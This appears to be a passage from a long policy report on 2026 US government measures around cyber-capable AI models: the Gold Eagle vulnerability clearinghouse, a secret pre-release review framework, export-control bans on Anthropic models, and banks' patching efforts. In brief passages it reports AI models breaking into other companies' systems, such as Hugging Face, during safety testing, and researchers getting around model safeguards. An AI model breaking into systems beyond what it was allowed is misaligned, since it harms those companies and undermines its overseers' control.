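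The White House promised defenders "prioritized and actionable" information about threats and repairs. When Gold Eagle launched, its administrators were still building a way to send out details of flaws without leaking them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. This is difficult because a warning detailed enough for thousands of banks to protect themselves may also be detailed enough for an attacker to find the flaw.

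Gold Eagle also depended on the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which was due to expire at the end of September. The senior official urged Congress to renew the law and said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

### The experts' objections

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked security specialists what they expected from Gold Eagle. Most thought it could help a little, but probably not with the tasks the White House had emphasised.

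One of those tasks was to stop organisations from wasting effort by searching the same software. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, pointed out that this can only work for those who take part. Researchers elsewhere will keep searching whatever they like and report flaws directly to the developers. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's searches.

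Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security company Chainguard, thought the concern about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become better at filtering out AI models' mistakes. Anthropic's figures partly support this, since outside firms confirmed nearly all the possible flaws they reviewed. But Anthropic filters its results carefully and pays people to check them, while the volunteers who maintain free software still receive reports from people who do neither.

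The experts were more enthusiastic about a role for the government after somebody confirms a flaw. The government knows which industries criminals and foreign spies are targeting, so it can help developers decide what to repair first. It can also tell the operators of a power plant or bank how to protect a system they cannot patch. Lorenc called this "a really important role for the government". By November, developers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported, which also suggests that help is most needed with repairs.

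Gold Eagle may not have enough people to review the reports. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center lacked the money for the analysts it would need, and reports might wait weeks or months for a person to look at them. Anthropic alone had reported an average of about 24 flaws a day since its April announcement. Most researchers will still go to the developers first, which would reduce the number of reports Gold Eagle receives but also leave it with incomplete information.

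A delay of weeks would defeat much of the purpose. In March the security company Mandiant said that exploits were appearing an average of seven days before patches. Even a bank that installs every patch immediately would then be exposed for about a week, and a quick warning with advice on limiting the damage may help it more than the patch.

Moussouris also worried that a single database of unpatched flaws would be "a juicy target" for criminals and foreign governments. This is a serious objection, because one break-in could give a thief information that would otherwise have to be stolen from many companies. Gold Eagle can reduce the danger by storing less or by deleting details once a patch is available, but it needs some information about each flaw to rank it.

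Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for Gold Eagle. He argued that private companies were already doing the job well, and that Congress had given the government's part of it to CISA, which he said the administration should restaff. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard had all started their own coordination projects in the preceding months. Lorenc's company runs one of these projects and Moussouris's advises organisations on handling reports of flaws, so both critics had a business interest in the matter. But Moussouris was among those who thought Gold Eagle could be valuable if the government ran it well.

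Companies may also hesitate to report a flaw that has no patch yet. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that the government had given few details of how it would protect companies that reported flaws. Banks had similar legal worries.

CISA's fact sheet of 14 August came closest to an official answer. It said CISA was helping to run Gold Eagle, which partly addresses the complaint that the Treasury lacks the expertise. It also said Gold Eagle was meant to supplement private efforts, not replace them. At a security conference that month, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" of flaws, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. None of this dealt with the shortage of analysts or the danger of a break-in.

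Moussouris wanted the government to set a baseline straight away for judging Gold Eagle's results, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". A useful baseline would record how many days pass between a report and a patch, and between a patch and its installation, rather than the number of reports received, which would measure only Gold Eagle's activity.

### The framework nobody could copy

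On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order keeps the classified test and the threshold for a "covered frontier model" secret, but not the framework. The official still saw no reason to "broadcast" the framework to everyone.

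Companies reviewed the evaluation framework at the White House the next day. They included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios reported in September that officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, so even the companies it was meant for had to work largely from memory.

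The public knows about the framework through people whom officials or attendees briefed. They told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, meaning its developer does not let others download it, and must have state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's 30 days, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Several agencies would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release, which makes sense because safeguards often change late.

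Excluding open models leaves a large gap. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so a check before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. The strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers would probably not volunteer for an American review anyway, which limits the harm. But American developers also release open models and could have taken part.

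The framework also has no process for telling the public about incidents that models cause before release. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then confirmed three similar incidents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in early August Meta became the third large developer to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. A government review in the last month before release would come too late to prevent accidents in a developer's earlier tests, but public reports could at least warn others.

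People in the industry also feared that, because of the secrecy, companies outside the meeting would know too little about the reviews to volunteer for them, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Officials had told the companies at the meeting that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

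On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked Trump to publish the White House's AI framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026) praised the administration's efforts on AI but argued that it should develop the review process openly. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

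The government has not publicly designated any model as a covered frontier model or named any trusted partner. Officials may have told developers privately, and the NSA may be using its test regularly, but outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme covers every leading model or none. A bank that wants early access does not know which models to ask for and has no published criteria to meet.

### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

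The clearest evidence of the government's power over new models comes from June, before the framework existed. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for the general public, with the additional safeguards it had promised in April. Anthropic gave fewer customers access to a related model, Mythos 5, which was more advanced at cybersecurity.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. It used export controls, which normally stop sensitive goods or technology from reaching foreigners. *Anthropic Halts Foreign Access To Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (Ranasinghe, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the ban applied inside and outside the United States, even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including American customers.

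The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The best argument the June episode offers for the order's scheme is that a pre-release review might have found the weakness before customers began to rely on the model. However, few models would stay on sale if one successful bypass were enough to justify a ban. Britain's AI Security Institute had also found a way around the safeguards on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had still been able to sell that model.

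Access returned in stages, and on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says the government had approved these organisations, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls them government organisations. If Axios is right, officials were deciding which private customers could use a commercial model. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on standards for assessing models' security.

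The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some routine tasks given to it, including coding and debugging, would now go to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). This presumably makes Fable 5 harder to misuse, but also less useful to bank programmers, who need the same capabilities to find and fix flaws.

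The government did not ban OpenAI's new models, but on 26 June the company said it would restrict them to "trusted partners" at the government's request. The order uses the same term, although the framework for choosing such partners was not due until August. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July after working closely with officials. On 21 July Google said that it too had given the government early access to a new model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

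### Whether the review was still voluntary

CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves previously chosen the members of Project Glasswing and Daybreak, their programmes for defenders. One of the two people said that future releases of this kind would need the government's explicit approval for each partner. CNBC also reported, citing an unnamed source, that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies' access.

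A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official told CNBC that testing and meetings were voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the ...".

That is hard to reconcile with what had happened to Anthropic. The export controls were compulsory, and Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The official may have meant only that the June order does not require approval, which is true. But a developer deciding whether to cooperate has to consider everything the government can do to it, and after June every developer knew that the government could take a model off the market three days after its launch.

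The Next Web argued that the secret test, the unpublished threshold and the 30-day preview created a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies could not publicly challenge. The secrecy does make informal pressure easier, because a company without a copy of the rules cannot show that officials broke them, and customers may never learn why a model is late.

Breaking Defense (2026) made the narrower point that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's part in the scheme. The NSA can designate a model without the developer's agreement, but under the order, a designation does not oblige the developer to do anything. The NSA also cannot test an unreleased model unless somebody provides it.

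There is also good evidence that review had not become a general requirement. The government banned two models from one company after a specific report about their safeguards. OpenAI's delay lasted less than two weeks. CNBC's boldest claims were about the future and came from unnamed people. The official descriptions of Gold Eagle cover reports of flaws and do not mention approving customers. The companies also kept running their own access schemes. OpenAI reorganised Daybreak into two tiers in August, and Anthropic introduced three tiers of access on 6 October. Officials could have approved these arrangements privately, but the schemes did not disappear, which CNBC had suggested might happen.

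No developer is known to have refused a review since the order, so the consequences of refusing are untested. The full title of *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the scheme a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". That fairly describes the position of the largest American developers. They can legally decline a review, but the risk of losing weeks of sales, as Anthropic did, makes it sensible to agree. Smaller companies seem to face much less pressure, and many will probably fall outside the framework.

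This was close to what David Sacks had predicted in May. In July he turned to his other worry, China. Moonshot AI had just introduced Kimi K3, which CNBC described as largely level with Fable and GPT-5.6. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote. In the later American and British tests, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks, so the general comparison overstated the danger to banks, though the tests could not show how long the lead would last.

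### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a further set of voluntary commitments at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, oversight by their boards, and audits, including independent ones. The commitments also cover protection against models getting into systems they should not, as had happened at Hugging Face, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

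The accord mainly concerns how a company manages itself, whereas the June order concerns individual models. The accord's reported terms do not change the 30-day review or give banks a new way to obtain a model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". But the accord could make the review more reliable, because an outside auditor could check, for example, whether the version a company gave the government was the one it later sold. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

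According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors before they know all the standards the auditors are supposed to check them against.

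## June to December 2026: what banks did with the models, and who went without them

By October, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, who had attended the April meeting at the Treasury, had said that the bank took on 1,000 contractors to help it patch software after models such as Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

### Bank of America's contractors

Moynihan gave this account to CNBC on 14 October, the day the bank published its third-quarter results. International Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026) reports that the contractors started between April and June and were still there in October. They joined about 3,000 of the bank's own staff, increasing the number of people doing this work by about a third. According to Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*, the bank hired them as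 consultants, which kept them out of its permanent headcount.

Moynihan said the contractors did "patching work" on software the bank buys as well as its own. Much of the job may therefore have been installing patches from companies such as Microsoft, which were searching their own products with AI. Every bank that uses those products has to install the same patches, whether or not it has had access to Mythos. Some headlines, including *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026), nevertheless gave the impression that Mythos had found all the flaws.

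The cost is less clear. Moynihan told analysts that the bank had spent a "couple hundred million plus" in the third quarter, but this included work on its anti-money-laundering controls. *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026), from the Chinese technology site CBINEWS, notes that he did not separate the two. The anti-money-laundering share could be large, because the bank had just agreed to pay $1.21 billion to settle with the Treasury's financial crimes unit, and the OCC had fined it another $750 million.

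If the contractors cost $100 to $150 an hour and worked 40 hours a week, 1,000 of them would cost roughly $52 million to $78 million over a 13-week quarter. That would leave more than $120 million for the bank's own staff, new software and the money-laundering work, though how it was divided among them is unknown.

Moynihan expected the cost to fall. "Once you patch, you don't have to patch as much," he said. This is true of the backlog of old flaws, because the bank has to fix each one only once. But a stronger model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, as Mozilla found when it ran Mythos Preview on a browser that Opus 4.6 had already searched. The contractors had also stayed for at least three months after the quarter in which they arrived, so the backlog was evidently not small.

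### Finding flaws or repairing them

Other banks had anonymously described similar work in May. Digital Today, a South Korean technology site, summarised a Reuters report in which large American banks with access to Mythos said it was finding hundreds to thousands of flaws of low to medium severity. The banks were bringing forward patches and software upgrades because some of these flaws could do much more damage when combined.

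Attackers can combine minor flaws, which makes it hard to decide what to repair first. A bank with 1,000 minor flaws has 499,500 possible pairs, and far more groups of three or four. Most of these combinations are harmless because the flaws are in unrelated systems, but rating the severity of each flaw separately does not show which ones an attacker could combine. The bank can repair everything, as Frank Elderson of the ECB wanted, or look for the most dangerous chains and repair one flaw in each. The second approach needs fewer patches but more expert judgment.

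Finding the flaws took effort too. One early user quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* said his team had to develop "a whole methodology" for using the model before it began looking for bugs. In the same article, a senior bank regulator said Mythos was as powerful as expected and very good at quickly connecting weaknesses, which might have taken people much longer.

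Still, repair seems to have been the harder part for banks that had the model. According to CBINEWS, Moynihan had sought outside help because he worried that the bank could not deal with all the problems quickly enough. In July he told Bloomberg Television that the tools would greatly change how much work banks had to do and how quickly, as 鲍 reported in *美银CEO加入担忧行列，警告Mythos正威胁金融系统安全*. Bank of America could reuse its method for finding flaws, but it has to test and install every patch on the systems that need it.

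The evidence for this comes mainly from one bank and a few unnamed sources, and it does not include how many flaws were repaired or how long each repair took. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase said on a spring earnings call that his bank was testing Mythos, which created "additional vulnerabilities" and might later offer better ways to strengthen the bank's defences. He thought banks were "rather well-protected" but some of what they relied on was not, according to American Banker's *'Knock on wood'*. International Business Times described Moynihan's figures as among the first from any large American company on the people and money it had devoted to the problem.

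### Which banks had access

JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, but other banks soon followed. Less than a week later, Insurance Journal published *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In May, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that named four more banks with access.

| Institution | Access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
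| JPMorganChase | Named partner from 7 April |
| Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley | Reportedly had it by 12 May |
| Smaller banks | Received some findings from larger banks by May |
| Federal Reserve | Still asking for it on 15 July |

Officials had invited the chiefs of six banks to the April meeting, and five of those banks had the model within about five weeks. The sixth, Wells Fargo, is not on Quartz's list or a similar one in American Banker, though both lists may be incomplete.

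Smaller banks depended on what the large ones told them. PYMNTS's *Banks Slash Patch Times as Anthropic’s Mythos Exposes Security Gaps*, citing Reuters, reported on 12 May that large banks were passing on information about the flaws. How much they could share is unclear, because Glasswing partners had signed confidentiality agreements that Anthropic loosened only later. The banks may have given general warnings at first and withheld the details.

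Such a warning is most useful when it concerns software that many banks share and comes with a patch or a way to limit the damage. If the flaw is in a product that a supplier runs for a small bank, the bank can do little except ask the supplier to fix it quickly. A supplier would find it harder to ignore a large bank. Moynihan said in July that Bank of America was checking that its suppliers did their own security work.

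In June Anthropic added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Banks without Mythos already had other options. GPT-5.5 had been on general sale since 23 April, and Anthropic had published advice for organisations that could not get Mythos. On 1 July Fable 5, the public model in the same class as Mythos, returned to the market with its extra safeguards. In mid-July Dimon, whose bank had been using Mythos for three months, was still uneasy about wide access. He compared releasing it to the public with giving individuals ballistic missiles, according to 鲍's article.

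The gap between large and small banks therefore mattered most in April and May. Since then, a shortage of people has probably hurt small banks more than the lack of a particular model. A bank with a handful of technical staff cannot bring in a thousand contractors, and a better model would mostly add to its list of repairs.

### The Federal Reserve without the model

The Federal Reserve had helped warn the banks about Mythos in April, but it had no access to the model for at least three months. CNBC drew attention to this in *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a report on little-noticed testimony from the week before.

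Kevin Warsh, who had succeeded Jerome Powell as chair of the Federal Reserve, told the Senate Banking Committee on 15 July that he was still seeking access to Mythos and other advanced models, both for the Fed and for other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said, but he did not say who was. The Fed would not tell CNBC whether it had since obtained Mythos.

Either Anthropic or the White House could have been responsible for the delay. Anthropic had chosen its first partners, but the White House had blocked an earlier attempt to add several dozen organisations. The government probably had access to share, because a senior official said that month that it would use Mythos to search for flaws as part of Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse.

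Even without access to Mythos, the Federal Reserve could install its suppliers' patches and search its own software with another model. CNBC therefore went too far in suggesting that the Fed might not be able to start dealing with its weaknesses until it had access. But the Fed operates payment systems that banks across the country use every day, so any flaw that only Mythos would have found could affect far more than one institution.

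The delay also made it harder to supervise banks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had promised in the spring to consider "effective supervisory approaches" as officials learned more about Mythos, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Without access to the model, her examiners had to learn about it from Anthropic, other agencies and the banks they examine. They could not run it on a bank's software to check whether the bank had missed anything important.

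### Warren's letter to Bessent

On 3 June, the day after Trump signed his order, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to ask what he was doing to protect banks from AI-assisted attacks (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She was the only senator to sign the letter.

She argued that the administration was weakening bank supervision just as the danger grew. She cited cuts at CISA and in the number of bank examiners, and said that Bessent had "merely convened a meeting" with the heads of big banks and asked Anthropic for access to Mythos. The letter does not mention the new order, which had just assigned Bessent's department to set up the clearinghouse.

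Her strongest point concerned a rule that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, had proposed in October 2025. Examiners can take action against a bank for an "unsafe or unsound practice". Under the proposal, poor cybersecurity could count as one only if it is likely, and not merely possible or plausible, to do material harm to the bank's finances.

An examiner would find that hard to show for a flaw nobody has yet exploited. The rule also doesn't suit the risk that worried the IMF. An attack through shared software may be unlikely at any one bank but still seriously endanger the country, because it could disable many banks at once. Regulators do have a reason to focus on material harm, because a bank that spends time answering minor complaints has less time for important repairs. A rule could still treat slow patching of widely shared software as a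 special case.

Warren asked for answers to eight questions by 16 June. The questions covered the causes of recent breaches at financial institutions, the effects of the proposed rule and the cuts at CISA, supplier monitoring, and preparations for zero-day attacks. As a member of the minority party, she could not compel Bessent to reply.

She also asked whether the Treasury had reviewed the rules on how often banks search for flaws and test their defences, and on programmes that invite outsiders to report flaws, sometimes for a reward. The Pentagon's programme, which began in 2016, had turned up more than 2,100 flaws. Such programmes made sense when flaws were hard to find, but a bank that already has thousands to repair might get more from spending the reward money on engineers.

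### The legal risk of reporting a flaw

Two days after Gold Eagle launched, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting its software flaws to the hub.

Suppose a bank finds a flaw in its own payment software, reports it on 1 August and needs six weeks to fix it. If thieves use the flaw on 1 September, the report proves that the bank had known about it for a month. Customers could cite the report in a lawsuit, much as critics of Equifax could point to the date of the government's warning. A regulator might also treat the report as evidence of poor maintenance. Banks have particular reason to worry because the Treasury, which manages Gold Eagle, also includes the OCC, which examines many of them.

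The main protection is the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. When its conditions apply, a company is protected from being sued for sharing the information, the public can't obtain it through a freedom of information request, and the company keeps its right to withhold confidential legal advice from opponents in court. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by the law firm Wiley, says the law also offers some protection from regulatory enforcement.

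K&L Gates saw two weaknesses in the law's protection. Congress had extended the law for short periods, with brief gaps between them, and a bank that reports during a gap could lose the protection. The law also may not cover every report to Gold Eagle, because it sets specific conditions for sharing with the federal government and Carnegie Mellon University runs the platform that handles the reports.

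The university's institute has some advantages as a go-between because, as a federally funded research centre, it must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. But the Pentagon sponsors it and is entitled to full disclosure of its affairs, so a bank cannot assume that a report it submits will stay within the institute.

There are other ways to reduce the risk. A separate federal programme for critical infrastructure information limits public disclosure and regulators' use of companies' submissions once officials have validated them. The platform accepts some anonymous reports. Wiley suggested that contracts between the government and participants could fill gaps in the law, and both firms advised companies to check their position before sending anything.

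None of this would necessarily protect a bank from a claim that it should have repaired the flaw sooner. The 2015 law covers the sharing of information, so a customer who lost money could presumably still sue over the flaw itself. A bank that stays silent also runs a risk, because searching its software with AI creates records of what it found and when, and a court could order it to hand them over. Reporting therefore adds less risk than it first appears to, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a bank to repair first and report later, which would leave other banks without the warning when they need it most.

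Researchers who find flaws have weaker protection than the companies. Under a Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or a state from prosecuting one, and any administration can change it.

Advice from state regulators may also raise the standard that courts expect of banks. New York's Department of Financial Services has advised the companies it regulates to review whether they need to find and fix flaws faster. A bank that kept its old schedule after that advice would find it harder to justify if an attacker got in.

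### Attacks on banks

Attackers were already a serious problem for banks before April. According to Warren's letter, financial companies suffered more data breaches than any other industry in 2025, for the second year in a row. Common attacks included break-ins through suppliers, the copying of card details at cash machines, and ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Suppliers accounted for 30% of breaches across all industries.

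A rise in breaches since April would prove little about Mythos, because attackers can also get into a bank with a stolen password or an old flaw. AI can also help with fraud by writing a convincing email. The $1.5 million transfer that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop was a fraud, not an attack on the bank's software. The spring alarm was about attackers using AI to find unknown flaws in banking software, or to turn a new patch into an exploit before banks could install the patch.

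Investigators can find it very hard to establish that this has happened. They may be able to work out which flaw an intruder used and whether a patch existed at the time, but the exploit will often look the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Anthropic or OpenAI might find the attacker's requests in their records, but there would be no such records if the attacker ran a downloaded model.

In his July letter, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England described the models' use so far as mainly defensive. This is the best official evidence of what had happened, but it covers only the first three months, and the absence of a known disaster over a few months could have several causes.

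Early repair is the explanation most flattering to the banks, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Bank of America's effort makes it plausible that banks removed some flaws in time. However, the bank was still using its contractors in October, so much of the work must have been unfinished in July. Many of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported also had no patch yet for banks to install.

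Restricted access probably gave more protection in the first weeks. Few criminals could use Mythos Preview, and those who tried GPT-5.5 had to get past OpenAI's monitors. This protection was bound to weaken as downloadable models improved, so the low number of attacks in spring is poor evidence of what would happen in autumn.

Some attacks may also have stayed secret. American banks must report serious incidents to their regulators within 36 hours, but those reports are confidential. A data theft could go undisclosed, or even unnoticed at first, and Equifax took more than two months to discover the theft of its data. But a bank could hardly hide an outage that stopped card payments across the country, so secrecy doesn't explain the absence of the simultaneous shutdowns that regulators feared most.

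Finally, the danger to well-defended banks may have been smaller than the warnings implied. Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said in April that an excellent human researcher could have found every flaw Mythos had found in Firefox, CBINEWS reports. Governments with skilled hackers could already find such flaws, if more slowly, and most criminals had cheaper ways to steal. Mythos could find many flaws quickly, but that helps an attacker only if they can then get through the rest of a bank's defences unnoticed. The public tests of Mythos Preview did not measure whether it could go unnoticed, because they included no defenders.

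The first months were quiet, most likely because access to the models was restricted and criminals had easier crimes available. Repairs should matter more as banks work through the backlog and attackers gain access to better models. Bank of America's spending is weak evidence of how great the danger was, because a careful bank would have done much the same work whether the chance of a major attack was 1% or 20%.
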